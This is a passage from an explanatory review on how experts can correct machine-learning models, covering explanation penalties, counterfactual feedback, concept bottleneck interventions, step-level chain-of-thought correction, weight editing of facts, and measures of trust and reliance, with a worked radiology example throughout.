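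The model must also be able to represent the right rule. On the five-by-five images, altered copies had little effect on a classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features, but a classifier that favours a few features shifted clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

### The sugar beet experiment

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) brought in a biologist's judgement in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, a study of a sugar beet disease. They cut discs from healthy leaves and from leaves they had infected with a fungus, laid the discs on agar, a nutrient gel, and took 2,410 hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. A network distinguished the two groups with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group). That accuracy was suspiciously high, because only about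 half of the infected samples had visible spots.

The researchers examined the network with Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse heatmap from one of a network's later layers. For infected samples, the heatmaps were bright over the agar, not the leaf, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

A plant biologist looked at the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers turned her judgement into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a version of the penalty that acts on the layer behind the Grad-CAM heatmap. They describe the interaction as simulated, since she gave one general judgement instead of correcting each image.

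The corrected network scored 95% on the original test images, four points less than before. To check whether it had really stopped using the agar, the researchers replaced the background of the test images in two ways:

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

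Before correction, the network did no better than chance on one of the altered sets, which is strong evidence that it had relied on the agar. The correction improved performance by 6 points on one altered set and 32 on the other, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how one removes the agar from the images. The corrected network still did worse on both altered sets than on the original images. It may still have used the agar a little, or the unnatural backgrounds may have disturbed it in some other way.

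The correction failed on ordinary colour versions of the same images. The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background completely. They think the visible colours contain too little information about the disease, so the network had nothing useful to rely on instead of the agar.

### Six methods compared

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six correction methods on digits and clothing with corner squares, and on a medical collection of skin images called ISIC19. They drew the feedback from masks of the known shortcuts, so this too is evidence about ideal corrections. The table gives test accuracy for four of the methods:

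| Correction | Digits | Clothing | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM heatmaps | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Reward for using the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Altered copies, as in CAIPI | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| None, on data without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

Two other penalties, which use different explainers, scored 87.6% and 76.7% on clothing. The gradient penalty and the altered copies did well on both planted shortcuts. (The uncorrected score on digits is higher than the 55% that Ross and colleagues reported, but the networks were not the same.)

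The reward method, HINT, did not improve the clothing classifier. It encourages the model to use the region that the expert considers relevant, but a model can use both that region and the square. Friedrich and colleagues add that experts usually find it easier to point out a wrong reason than to specify the right one. Schramowski and colleagues make the same argument about plant disease, where even a specialist may not know what an early infection looks like.

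No method improved accuracy on the skin images. No version of these images without the shortcut was available for comparison, so the result can't show whether the corrections failed or whether using the shortcut raised accuracy on the test.

### When only the heatmap improves

The penalty applies to the model's explanation but is meant to change its behaviour. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drives the output. Otherwise, training can make the heatmap look right while the model still relies on the shortcut.

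Friedrich and colleagues used a "wrong reason" score to measure how strongly an explanation still points to the shortcut. On the skin images, the penalty on Grad-CAM heatmaps cut the score from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with Grad-CAM, but only from 63.6% to 34.7% when the same models were measured with LIME. A dermatologist who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps would think the model had stopped using the shortcut.

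Explanations can also exaggerate a problem. On clothing images, the gradient penalty restored accuracy to the level of a network trained without squares, but Grad-CAM and LIME still gave wrong-reason scores of 24.2% and 27.4%. The explainer used in training is the least informative check of a corrected model, because training directly optimised its output.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, found that the penalty rarely beat training on labels alone. One reason they give is that many heatmaps are unreliable guides to what a model uses. The other is that the label loss and the penalty can push the model's parameters in opposite directions, so the updates partly cancel. Their training sets were small, mostly between 10 and 1,000 images, and most of their tests had no planted shortcut. These conditions are quite different from a large dataset with one conspicuous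 square, so their result doesn't contradict the successes in the table. But it suggests that a hospital shouldn't expect the penalty to improve a classifier in general.

In one method, the expert highlights a small region of the image that is enough to justify the label. The software first updates the whole network on the labels. It then shows the network a copy of the image with only that region visible, and adjusts one extra layer so that the full image produces internal features similar to the copy's. Alternating between the two steps keeps learning the labels from conflicting with learning the expert's reasons.

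Tao and Shokri judged the result by accuracy rather than heatmaps. They trained networks to distinguish simple drawings of foxes, with triangular heads, from drawings of cats, with round heads, then tested them on the heads alone. With 50 training drawings, networks trained on labels alone reached 58.7% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the gradient penalty and 77.2% for the new method. With 1,000 drawings, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. The highlighted regions were ready-made, and no expert took part.

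A developer can test whether a model relies on a shortcut by erasing it, swapping it between classes or randomising it, and then measuring the accuracy. The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues and the replacement of the agar were both tests of this kind. They are the best reply to the worry about unfaithful explanations because their results don't depend on any explainer, although they cover only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test.

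### Judging altered images instead of marking regions

Experts can use a mask to mark a region of an image, but some shortcuts aren't confined to one region. Zech and colleagues found clues to the hospital across most of the X-ray, so masking the token isn't enough. Heatmaps can also fail to show that a model is sensitive to size, position or colour, and they can't highlight something that is absent.

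*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses an image generator to alter an image until the classifier changes its answer. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him.) A teacher, who may be a person or a program, compares the altered image, called a counterfactual, with the original and judges whether the true class has changed too.

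Suppose the generator changes our classifier's prediction from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" by altering only the token. The radiologist answers that the patient still has pneumonia, and the software adds the altered scan to the training data with that label. As in CAIPI, the model then learns from a copy with an irrelevant change, but the radiologist doesn't have to find the token, outline it or know in advance that it matters. The generator finds a change that affects the classifier, and she needs only medical knowledge to judge it.

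In one of their datasets, toxicologists classify follicles in rat ovaries as resting or growing by the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a classifier can do well using size alone. A mask can't mark size as irrelevant without covering the follicle itself, but a biologist can easily judge that a resting follicle is still resting after the generator has enlarged it.

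Bender and colleagues measured accuracy for each class with and without the shortcut, and averaged the four figures. On the follicles, the average rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, compared with 79.8% for the best of the other methods. On synthetic images of a square against a background, it rose from 51.1% to 94.5%. On tissue slides from several hospitals, another method did slightly better (81.3% against 78.7%), but the researchers had given the other methods a record of exactly which images contained the shortcut.

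Most of these judgements came from an oracle, a second model trained on data without the artificial correlation. A hospital that had such a model wouldn't need to correct its classifier. A human teacher took part in only one comparison, on the synthetic squares, and improved the classifier less than the oracle did. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing. The benefit therefore came from the judgements and not merely from the extra images. Evidence from specialists on medical images is still missing.

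The method also depends heavily on the image generator. With three older generators, accuracy on the tissue slides stayed the same or fell, and with two of them, accuracy on the synthetic squares stayed at 51.1%. Bender and colleagues themselves call human feedback impractical when an experiment needs judgements on thousands of images.

### What correction costs

A corrected model often scores lower on the original test set. In a second experiment by Schramowski and colleagues, a classifier had learned to recognise photographs of horses by a source tag in the corner. After correction, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, but its accuracy across five kinds of object fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected if the test photographs contain the same tag, because the tag would have inflated the old score. However, a penalty can also damage useful features, and a lower score on the original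 test set could have either cause.

The same uncertainty applies to *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, by Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026). They trained a classifier to label people in photographs as male or female, a task in which models often rely on stereotyped backgrounds. They then corrected it with CAIPI, the penalty, or both, using existing outlines of the people as simulated feedback. Before correction, 74% of the heatmap's intensity fell on the background. The best of 22 set-ups reduced this to 49%, but accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 and rose by less than one percentage point in the other two.

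Satriani and colleagues also report that the errors became more evenly divided between women and men. In one of their examples, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%, but accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. By these figures, the number of misclassified women rose from about 14 to about 18 per 100 test images, so the balance improved only because errors on men rose even more. The outlines also included people's clothes, so a classifier that judged by clothing would not have been penalized for it.

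Their comparison of which images to correct is more useful. Correcting images that the model had classified correctly with over 90% confidence usually shifted the heatmaps towards the person more than correcting uncertain ones did. It also gave higher accuracy when the penalty was used alone. These results fit the formula above, in which the penalty is strongest on confident predictions, although Satriani and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also suggest that an expert could label the uncertain images, where a label changes the model most, and check the model's reasons on some confident ones, where a label alone changes almost nothing.

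Checking reasons takes time, and Schramowski and colleagues say it is an open question how many corrections a model needs. Teso and Kersting cite earlier work in which people found it easy to mark evidence, sometimes easier than labelling. Marking the edge of a tumour takes longer than marking a word in a document, though. Tao and Shokri argue that a team that already knows the shortcut would do better to remove it from the images and train on clean data. That is good advice for a token in the corner of an image, but it doesn't help when the shortcut is the size of a follicle.

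They also give prices for crowd workers, who receive 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box on it. If workers are paid for both, an explained image costs as much as four labelled ones. In their tests, explanations reduced the number of images needed by a factor of at least three and sometimes ten, so adding boxes would save money in only some cases. A radiologist's outlines and labels both cost far more than a crowd worker's, but for a rare disease there may be no more scans to label instead.

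## What can an expert correct without retraining the model?

Every correction described so far works through training, so a radiologist who marks a token in the morning may see no effect on the scans she reads that afternoon. Some systems instead let an expert change an intermediate result and get a new answer straight away. Engineers can also change a single fact inside a language model without retraining it.

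### Overwriting a concept

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. One part of the network, g, estimates a list of concepts from the input x. A second part, f, computes the answer from those estimates alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to turn an ordinary network into one by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss for wrong concept estimates. The training data therefore need concept labels as well as answers.

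Their main test used knee X-rays. The answer was the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts were findings that radiologists grade anyway, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Here is a smaller version with invented weights:

severity = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs + 0.1 × calcification.

Suppose g grades one knee as 1 for narrowing, 2 for spurs and 0 for calcification. The severity is then 0.5 + 0.8 + 0, or 1.3. The radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its grade to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.5. She can also check what the model would predict if the narrowing were grade 3. With spurs still at 0, the severity would be 1.5.

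Koh and colleagues simulated the expert by replacing the model's estimates with the values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3 points of severity. Even without corrections, the model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, with an error of 0.418 against 0.441. On a second task, naming the species of a bird from a photograph, the best bottleneck model was less accurate than an ordinary network, getting 19.9% of the birds wrong compared with 17.5%.

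How developers train the two parts affects how well corrections work. If f is trained on the true concept values, the values an expert enters are like its training inputs. If it is trained on g's estimates, it adapts to the patterns in those estimates, and a corrected value differs slightly from what it was trained on. In the knee test, the version trained on true values did a little worse than the other without corrections, but better once all ten concepts were corrected. Corrections also helped less when f was a simple weighted sum, as in the example above, than when it was a small network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

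### Which concept to correct first

The bird model has 112 concepts, more than anyone will check. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared ways of choosing which ones to correct. Halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when the software started with the concepts it was least certain about. This is uncertainty sampling again, applied to concepts instead of scans, and it likewise misses mistakes the model is confident about. Starting with the concepts whose predictions were furthest from the truth worked very well in every test, but software can't do that without already knowing the correct values.

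The bird figures overstate how well correction works in general, because the researchers had given every bird of a species the same concept values. A fully corrected list therefore identifies the species, and the error fell to zero. On photographs of skin disease, where patients with the same diagnosis can have different findings, about 29% of the answers were still wrong after every concept had its true value. Shared values can also make an accurate correction cause an error. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts, so a user who correctly enters "white" for an unusual one can push the model to the wrong species.

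An expert may also be unable to tell whether a concept is present. A common shortcut in simulations is to set a concept to "absent" when that part of the bird is out of view. Shin and colleagues found that this raised the error more than sevenfold on images where the model already had every concept right.

A better option is to let the expert enter a probability. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, found that models trained only on definite labels performed poorly with such entries, and that training on uncertain labels helped, as long as they were not too uncertain. They then collected probabilities from 89 crowd workers, who were not bird experts. Some of these entries corrected a wrong prediction, and others made a right one wrong. In older data where people had only ticked "probably", the results depended heavily on the number the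 software assigned to that word.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that simulated corrections, which gave the model the concepts present in each image, raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, from 81.74% to 87.06%. The corrections fixed 41% of the wrong answers but made 2.67% of the right ones wrong.

Results with real people are more modest. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise ten skin images each and a model that was right on 70% of them. Seven clinicians used sliders to change concepts, and 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The researchers reported no significant gain in accuracy. All 12 clinicians had the sliders, so the study can't isolate their effect.

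*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of lay participants. In the first study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time unaided, 81% with the model's answer, 83% when they also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could edit those concepts. The differences among the three groups with a model were not significant. Across this study and a second one on sparrows, concepts helped only when people found the task difficult, could easily recognise the concepts and actively used the controls.

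### When a correct value makes the answer worse

A model's concept estimates can encode information unrelated to the concept, a fault researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, because the name helped it predict "male".

An accurate correction can make a model's prediction worse. In another invented knee model, spurs are either present (1) or absent (0), and the predicted severity is 3 × the spur score. During training, g has learned to give intermediate scores that track severity, because that lowers the loss on the answer. A patient with a small spur and mild disease, of true severity 1, gets a spur score of 0.4, so the predicted severity is 1.2, which is nearly right. But a score of 0.4 counts as "absent", so the radiologist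 corrects it to "present". This raises the score to 1 and the predicted severity to 3. The prediction is now worse because the correction removed the information about severity that the intermediate score carried.

Koh and colleagues saw a mild case of this. When they gave the concept loss very little weight in training, corrections slightly increased the error. Shin and colleagues found that corrections raised the error on the skin images unless f had learned from true concept values, and they suspected that leakage was the cause.

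One way to detect leakage is to compare the model with the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. If that predictor could reach 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the extra 6 points are a sign of leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by this surplus, except in models designed to let information bypass the concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against forbidding leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has no concept for "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles, and if it can use only the concepts on its list, it will be inaccurate even when each one encodes only what it is meant to. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing the extra information and training the model to answer well when every concept has its true value, so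 that correcting a concept doesn't erase information the model needs.

Few experts will correct every concept, so Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested what happens when only some are corrected. Their bird models had 50 concepts and a separate channel for other information, which corrections did not change. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training objective, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the random correction orders they tried, the average loss rose above its starting level at some point. Adding a penalty for each single correction that increases the loss reduced that share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

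The harm was small on average. At the worst point in an order of corrections, the loss rose by 0.0054, or by 0.0004 with the new penalty. But these figures are averages over many birds, and a doctor who corrects three findings on one patient has no way to know whether the corrections made that patient's prediction worse. Verghese and colleagues think f comes to depend on particular combinations of concept estimates and extra information, including g's usual mistakes, so a partly corrected list can be a combination that f was not trained on. Harm was more common when the concepts left more of the task unexplained.

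### Commenting on one step of written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before their answer, called chain-of-thought reasoning. A user who finds a mistake in one of these steps can normally only complain about the whole response and hope the next one is better. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a system that lets the user correct the step itself.

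The prompt contains one worked example, which shows the model how to divide its answer into self-contained steps and tag each part as a fact, a premise, an intermediate result and so on. The tags also record which earlier parts each part depends on. The software turns the tagged answer into a page of separate boxes, and clicking a statement highlights everything it depends on.

Suppose a radiologist asks by what percentage a nodule has grown, from 8 mm to 10 mm. The model writes:

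1. The first measurement was 8 mm and the second was 10 mm.
2. The difference is 2 mm.
3. Dividing 2 by 10 gives 20%.
4. The nodule has grown by 20%.

She comments on step 3 that the divisor should be the first measurement. The system keeps steps 1 and 2, sends them to the model with her comment, and has it rewrite the rest, ideally ending at 25%. Keeping the earlier steps saves work and prevents new mistakes in them, but it also preserves any mistake she overlooked there.

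The new format did not reduce the models' accuracy. On 1,319 school-level maths problems, the largest model got 95.9% right with the new format and 95.3% with ordinary reasoning, while the smallest got 48.7% and 36.7%. However, answers in the new format were about three times as long.

Schröppel then recruited 122 lay participants for an online experiment. He excluded 25 who failed attention checks and 36 who repeatedly copied text, a possible sign that they were using outside tools. This left 80, so 19 people must have been excluded for both reasons. Of the 80, 37 saw the structured steps and 43 saw ordinary reasoning. Each person checked four solutions to maths problems, two right and two wrong, and gave feedback on any they judged wrong. The model then revised its answer.

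| Measure | Structured steps | Ordinary reasoning | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Perceived usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 | Yes |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 | No |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% | No |
| Wrong answers that feedback repaired | 36% | 60% | No |

The first three rows are opinions from a questionnaire, and the last two are measures of performance. People liked the structured steps better, but there is no sign that they checked or corrected the model better, and both performance figures lean towards them doing worse. The opinions are also weaker evidence than they look, because Schröppel used one-sided tests for them and two-sided tests for performance. On a two-sided test, the result for usefulness would have missed the usual threshold for significance.

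The repair rates are especially rough because they cover only people who recognised at least one wrong solution, which was 13 of the 37 given structured steps and 24 of the 43 given ordinary reasoning. Nearly two thirds of the people given structured steps never recognised a wrong solution, although half of the solutions they saw were wrong. Schröppel suggests that the longer text may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer layout. The experiment would be worth repeating with shorter steps, and with specialists working on problems in their own field.

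Reasoning will be harder to check in models that produce longer traces. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool for finding errors in long traces, including one of 97 steps. The tool outlines in red the steps that an earlier error has affected, so a user can trace them back to that error. In an interview, one user traced a series of impossible values to a single subtraction error.

### Editing a fact in the weights

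If the radiologist's hospital replaces drug A with drug B as its first choice for a disease, a language model may keep recommending A. Commenting on the answer corrects the model only in that conversation. An engineer can correct it in all conversations by editing the model's internal numbers, called weights.

Many editing methods treat a layer of the network as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, called the key, represents the subject (here the disease). The layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and the result Wk carries what the model has stored about the subject. The software searches for a new result, v*, that would make the model answer "drug B", and then changes the matrix so that the old key produces it. In the simplest form, the new matrix is

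W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Suppose the key k is (1, 0) and the stored result has to change by (−2, 2). Another disease with the key (0, 1) is unaffected. But a disease with the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k, so its result also changes, by (−1.2, 1.2). Practical methods choose the change more carefully to limit such unintended side effects.

An edit should also carry over to whatever the new fact implies. RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, tests both the implications and the side effects. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of that name, gives results for 100 single edits about well-known subjects, with two older methods for comparison. The questions in the table are invented to fit the hospital's case:

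| Test | Question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical implication | For which disease is B the first choice? | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| A fact about the new answer | Who makes the first-choice drug for the disease? | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Reaching the subject indirectly | What is the first-choice drug for the disease that Mr Hall has? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another name for the subject | The first question, with the disease's older name | 13% | 100% | 100% |
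| Other valid answers | Which other drugs treat the disease? | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject | What are its symptoms? | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The newer methods reliably store the sentence, even under another name, but the model mostly fails to draw conclusions from it. In terms of the lookup table, one possible reason is that a question starting from drug B uses B's key, but the edit changed what the model retrieves for the disease's key. The last row is also worrying, because the model got half of the other facts about the subject wrong after an edit with SUIT.

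*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cautions that the benchmark behind such tables scores only the edits that first pass a check that they worked. In the paper's tests, from 18 to 99 edits out of 100 passed. Percentages for different methods can therefore describe different sets of edits, and they all leave out the edits that failed outright. The paper also found a similar weakness in two conventional models, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, which kept between 41% and 65% of the other facts about an edited subject.

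Removing knowledge has side effects too. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for making a model forget dangerous biology. All eight also lowered the model's accuracy on neighbouring topics, most of all on those closest to the target.

Instead of editing the weights, the software can add the new fact to every relevant prompt. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this beat weight edits in the original RippleEdits tests, where the weight edits scored below 50%. It also lets a pharmacist read and change the text of a hospital's drug list.

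### Reach, speed and undoing a mistake

| | Overwriting a concept | Commenting on a step | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One case | One answer | All later answers that use the fact |
| Speed | Immediate | As long as the model takes to rewrite | Needs an engineer, then testing |
| Undoing it | Restore the old value | Return to the earlier draft | Restore the old weights, losing any later edits |
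| What the expert can check | The new answer for this case | The new steps and answer | Only the questions that somebody thinks to ask |

Changing a concept or commenting on a step corrects only the current case, so the model will report the same false bone spur in the next knee image with the same flaw. If the hospital did train the model on these corrections, a corrected concept would be more informative than a corrected answer.

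If the radiologist wrongly removes a spur, she can put it back. A mistaken fact edit is harder to notice, because the pharmacist who requested it would get the right answer when she asked the model for the first-choice drug, even if the model had forgotten the symptoms. A weight edit therefore needs test questions prepared in advance, including questions whose answers it shouldn't change.

### Whether the visible steps drive the answer

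Overwriting a concept or repairing a step helps only if the model uses that concept or step. As with penalties on explanations, an expert can fix the error she sees and leave its real cause in place.

In a strict bottleneck, the model must base its answer on the concepts, but it may estimate them using a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier work in which accurate concept estimates relied on parts of the image unrelated to the concept. If the model can bypass the concepts, it may barely use them. An expert can test whether the model uses a concept by deliberately entering a wrong value. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applies this idea, because a model that bypasses its concepts should gain less from right values and lose less from wrong ones. If the radiologist adds a severe spur to a healthy knee and the predicted severity stays at 0, she has little reason to spend time on that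 concept.

Written reasoning can be tested in the same way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) alters a step and checks how the model continues. In one example, a girl with five apples buys three more, and the altered step changes three to seven, for a total of 12. The model may continue with 12, in which case the step matters. It may correct the discrepancy and return to eight. Or it may continue with eight without addressing the change, which suggests that the answer didn't come from the written step.

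When an expert comments on a step in Schröppel's system, the model receives both the comment and the steps it has kept, so a better answer may come from a hint in the comment rather than from corrected reasoning. This hardly matters for the nodule, because the radiologist can do the division herself, but it matters more when she can't check the answer independently and takes the tidy new steps as evidence that it is right.

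## How are trust and reliance measured?

An expert who accepts a model's answer may trust the model, have checked the answer, or have already thought the same thing. To tell these apart, researchers use three kinds of measure: questionnaires about trust, people's estimates of a system's accuracy, and records of what people do with its advice.

### Asking people how much they trust a system

A trust questionnaire is a list of statements that people rate. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", each rated from 1 to 7. The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. In a validation study by McGrath and colleagues, scores on both changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted whether people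 intended to rely on the system.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the most commonly used trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. The 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them. The questionnaire's designers had assumed that all its items measure one thing, but the ratings fitted two factors, trust and distrust. A single total can hide this difference. For example, our radiologist may find the classifier useful but still be wary of it since she saw the token, and her total could match that of a colleague who has no opinion either way.

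Questionnaire scores predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow its advice, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. People who based their decisions on the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance, so a high score may partly reflect less checking of the evidence. Greater trust also does not always mean greater reliance. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking the experts.

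A questionnaire at the end of a session doesn't measure how trust changed during it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) treats trust as rising and falling from one decision to the next, and proposes showing explanations that support the AI's advice only when trust is low.

### Comparing trust with accuracy

None of these scores shows whether the system deserves the trust. Researchers can partly assess this by asking people how many cases out of 100 they think the system gets right and comparing the answer with the true figure. Suppose the classifier is right on 80 of 100 new scans. A demonstration that raises the radiologist's estimate from 65 to 80 has calibrated her trust. If it instead raises her estimate from 80 to 95, it has made her overconfident, though a trust questionnaire could show the same increase in both cases.

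Correcting a model can also change the accuracy that an expert's trust should match. If a repair lowers a classifier's accuracy to 75%, and a radiologist, pleased to have helped, raises her estimate of it to 85%, her trust has risen while the model has got worse. A study of correction therefore has to measure the accuracy of each version of the model, as well as the expert's trust before and after the correction.

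People can estimate a model's accuracy correctly without knowing which cases it gets wrong. One radiologist may know that the classifier fails on scans with a token, while another knows only that it fails on a fifth of all scans. Both would estimate its accuracy at 80%, but only the first can tell when to overrule it. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) suggest a more detailed test, asking people to predict what the AI will output on particular cases. This shows how well people understand the system, but not whether they act on that understanding.

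### The judge-advisor design

Behaviour is harder to interpret than it looks. If a radiologist's report agrees with the classifier, she may have followed it or reached the same conclusion unaided. The usual remedy comes from research on human advice, where the "judge" is the person who decides and the "advisor" is the source of the advice:

1. The person answers without help.
2. She sees the advice.
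3. She answers again, and may keep her first answer or change it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used this kind of procedure.

Suppose our radiologist reads 100 scans this way. She and the AI are both right at first on 60, only the AI is right on 20, only she is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. Alone, she would score 70% and the AI 80%. Her reliance shows only in the 30 cases where they disagree:

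| First answer | Advice | What she does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | Holds | Under-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Holds | Correct self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 4 |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these counts into two scores. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the advice when her first answer is wrong and the advice is right, here 14 / 20, or 0.70. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong, here 6 / 10, or 0.60.

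Her final accuracy is 60 + 14 + 6, or 80%, which is higher than her unaided score but only equal to the AI's. She would have reached 90% if she had switched to the AI's answer in all 20 cases where only the AI was right and kept her own in all 10 where only she was right. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so hers falls just short of their standard.

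### Reading the two scores together

Sixteen of the 22 studies report final accuracy, which can't distinguish the radiologist from two hypothetical colleagues who also reach 80%, though all three need different help. The first colleague copies the AI every time, and so scores 1.00 for accepting right advice and 0.00 for rejecting wrong advice. The second never accepts wrong advice but accepts only half of the right advice, and so scores 0.50 and 1.00.

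Each score is also easy to misread alone, because somebody who rarely changes her mind will have high self-reliance whatever the advice. Random switching provides a baseline for comparison. If the radiologist switched at random in 60% of disagreements, her scores would average 0.60 and 0.40, and random switching at any other rate would also give average scores that add up to 1. Her actual scores add up to 1.30, because she accepted 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so she could partly tell right advice from wrong.

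In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 lay participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who saw the AI's advice without explanations scored 0.30 for accepting right advice and 0.72 for rejecting wrong advice. They therefore accepted about 30% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, so they seem mostly to have kept their first answers regardless, though the researchers took the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants who saw explanations did a little better, scoring 0.39 and 0.69. Average trust was 4.45 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the difference.

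Reporting both scores matters because a change in the system can improve one while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only highlighted features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A single combined score can hide this trade-off. It can also rise just because people follow all advice more often, if most of the advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without (37.7% and 40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

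Studies also count over-reliance in different ways. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use the two relative scores. Another ten use the traditional approach, which counts every final answer that matches wrong advice, regardless of the first answer. In our example, the AI is wrong on 20 scans, and the radiologist's final answer matches it on 14 of them. She switched to the wrong answer on four and had already made the same mistake herself on the other ten. The traditional over-reliance rate is therefore 70%, while the relative rate is 40%, because she gave up a right answer in four of the ten cases where she had one. Under-reliance is lower with the traditional approach, at 7.5% of all right advice (6 of 80) compared with 30% of the cases where she needed the advice. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if both used the same method.

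### Misjudging advice and misusing it

A person can lose accuracy by following advice too often or too rarely overall, or by following it on the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and can choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. The comparison uses four scores, given here for our radiologist:

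- The baseline, R₀, is the better of the person alone and the AI alone: 80.
- The benchmark, R, is the ideal decision-maker's score: 90.
- The actual score, B, is what the person achieved: 80.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as this person does: 88.

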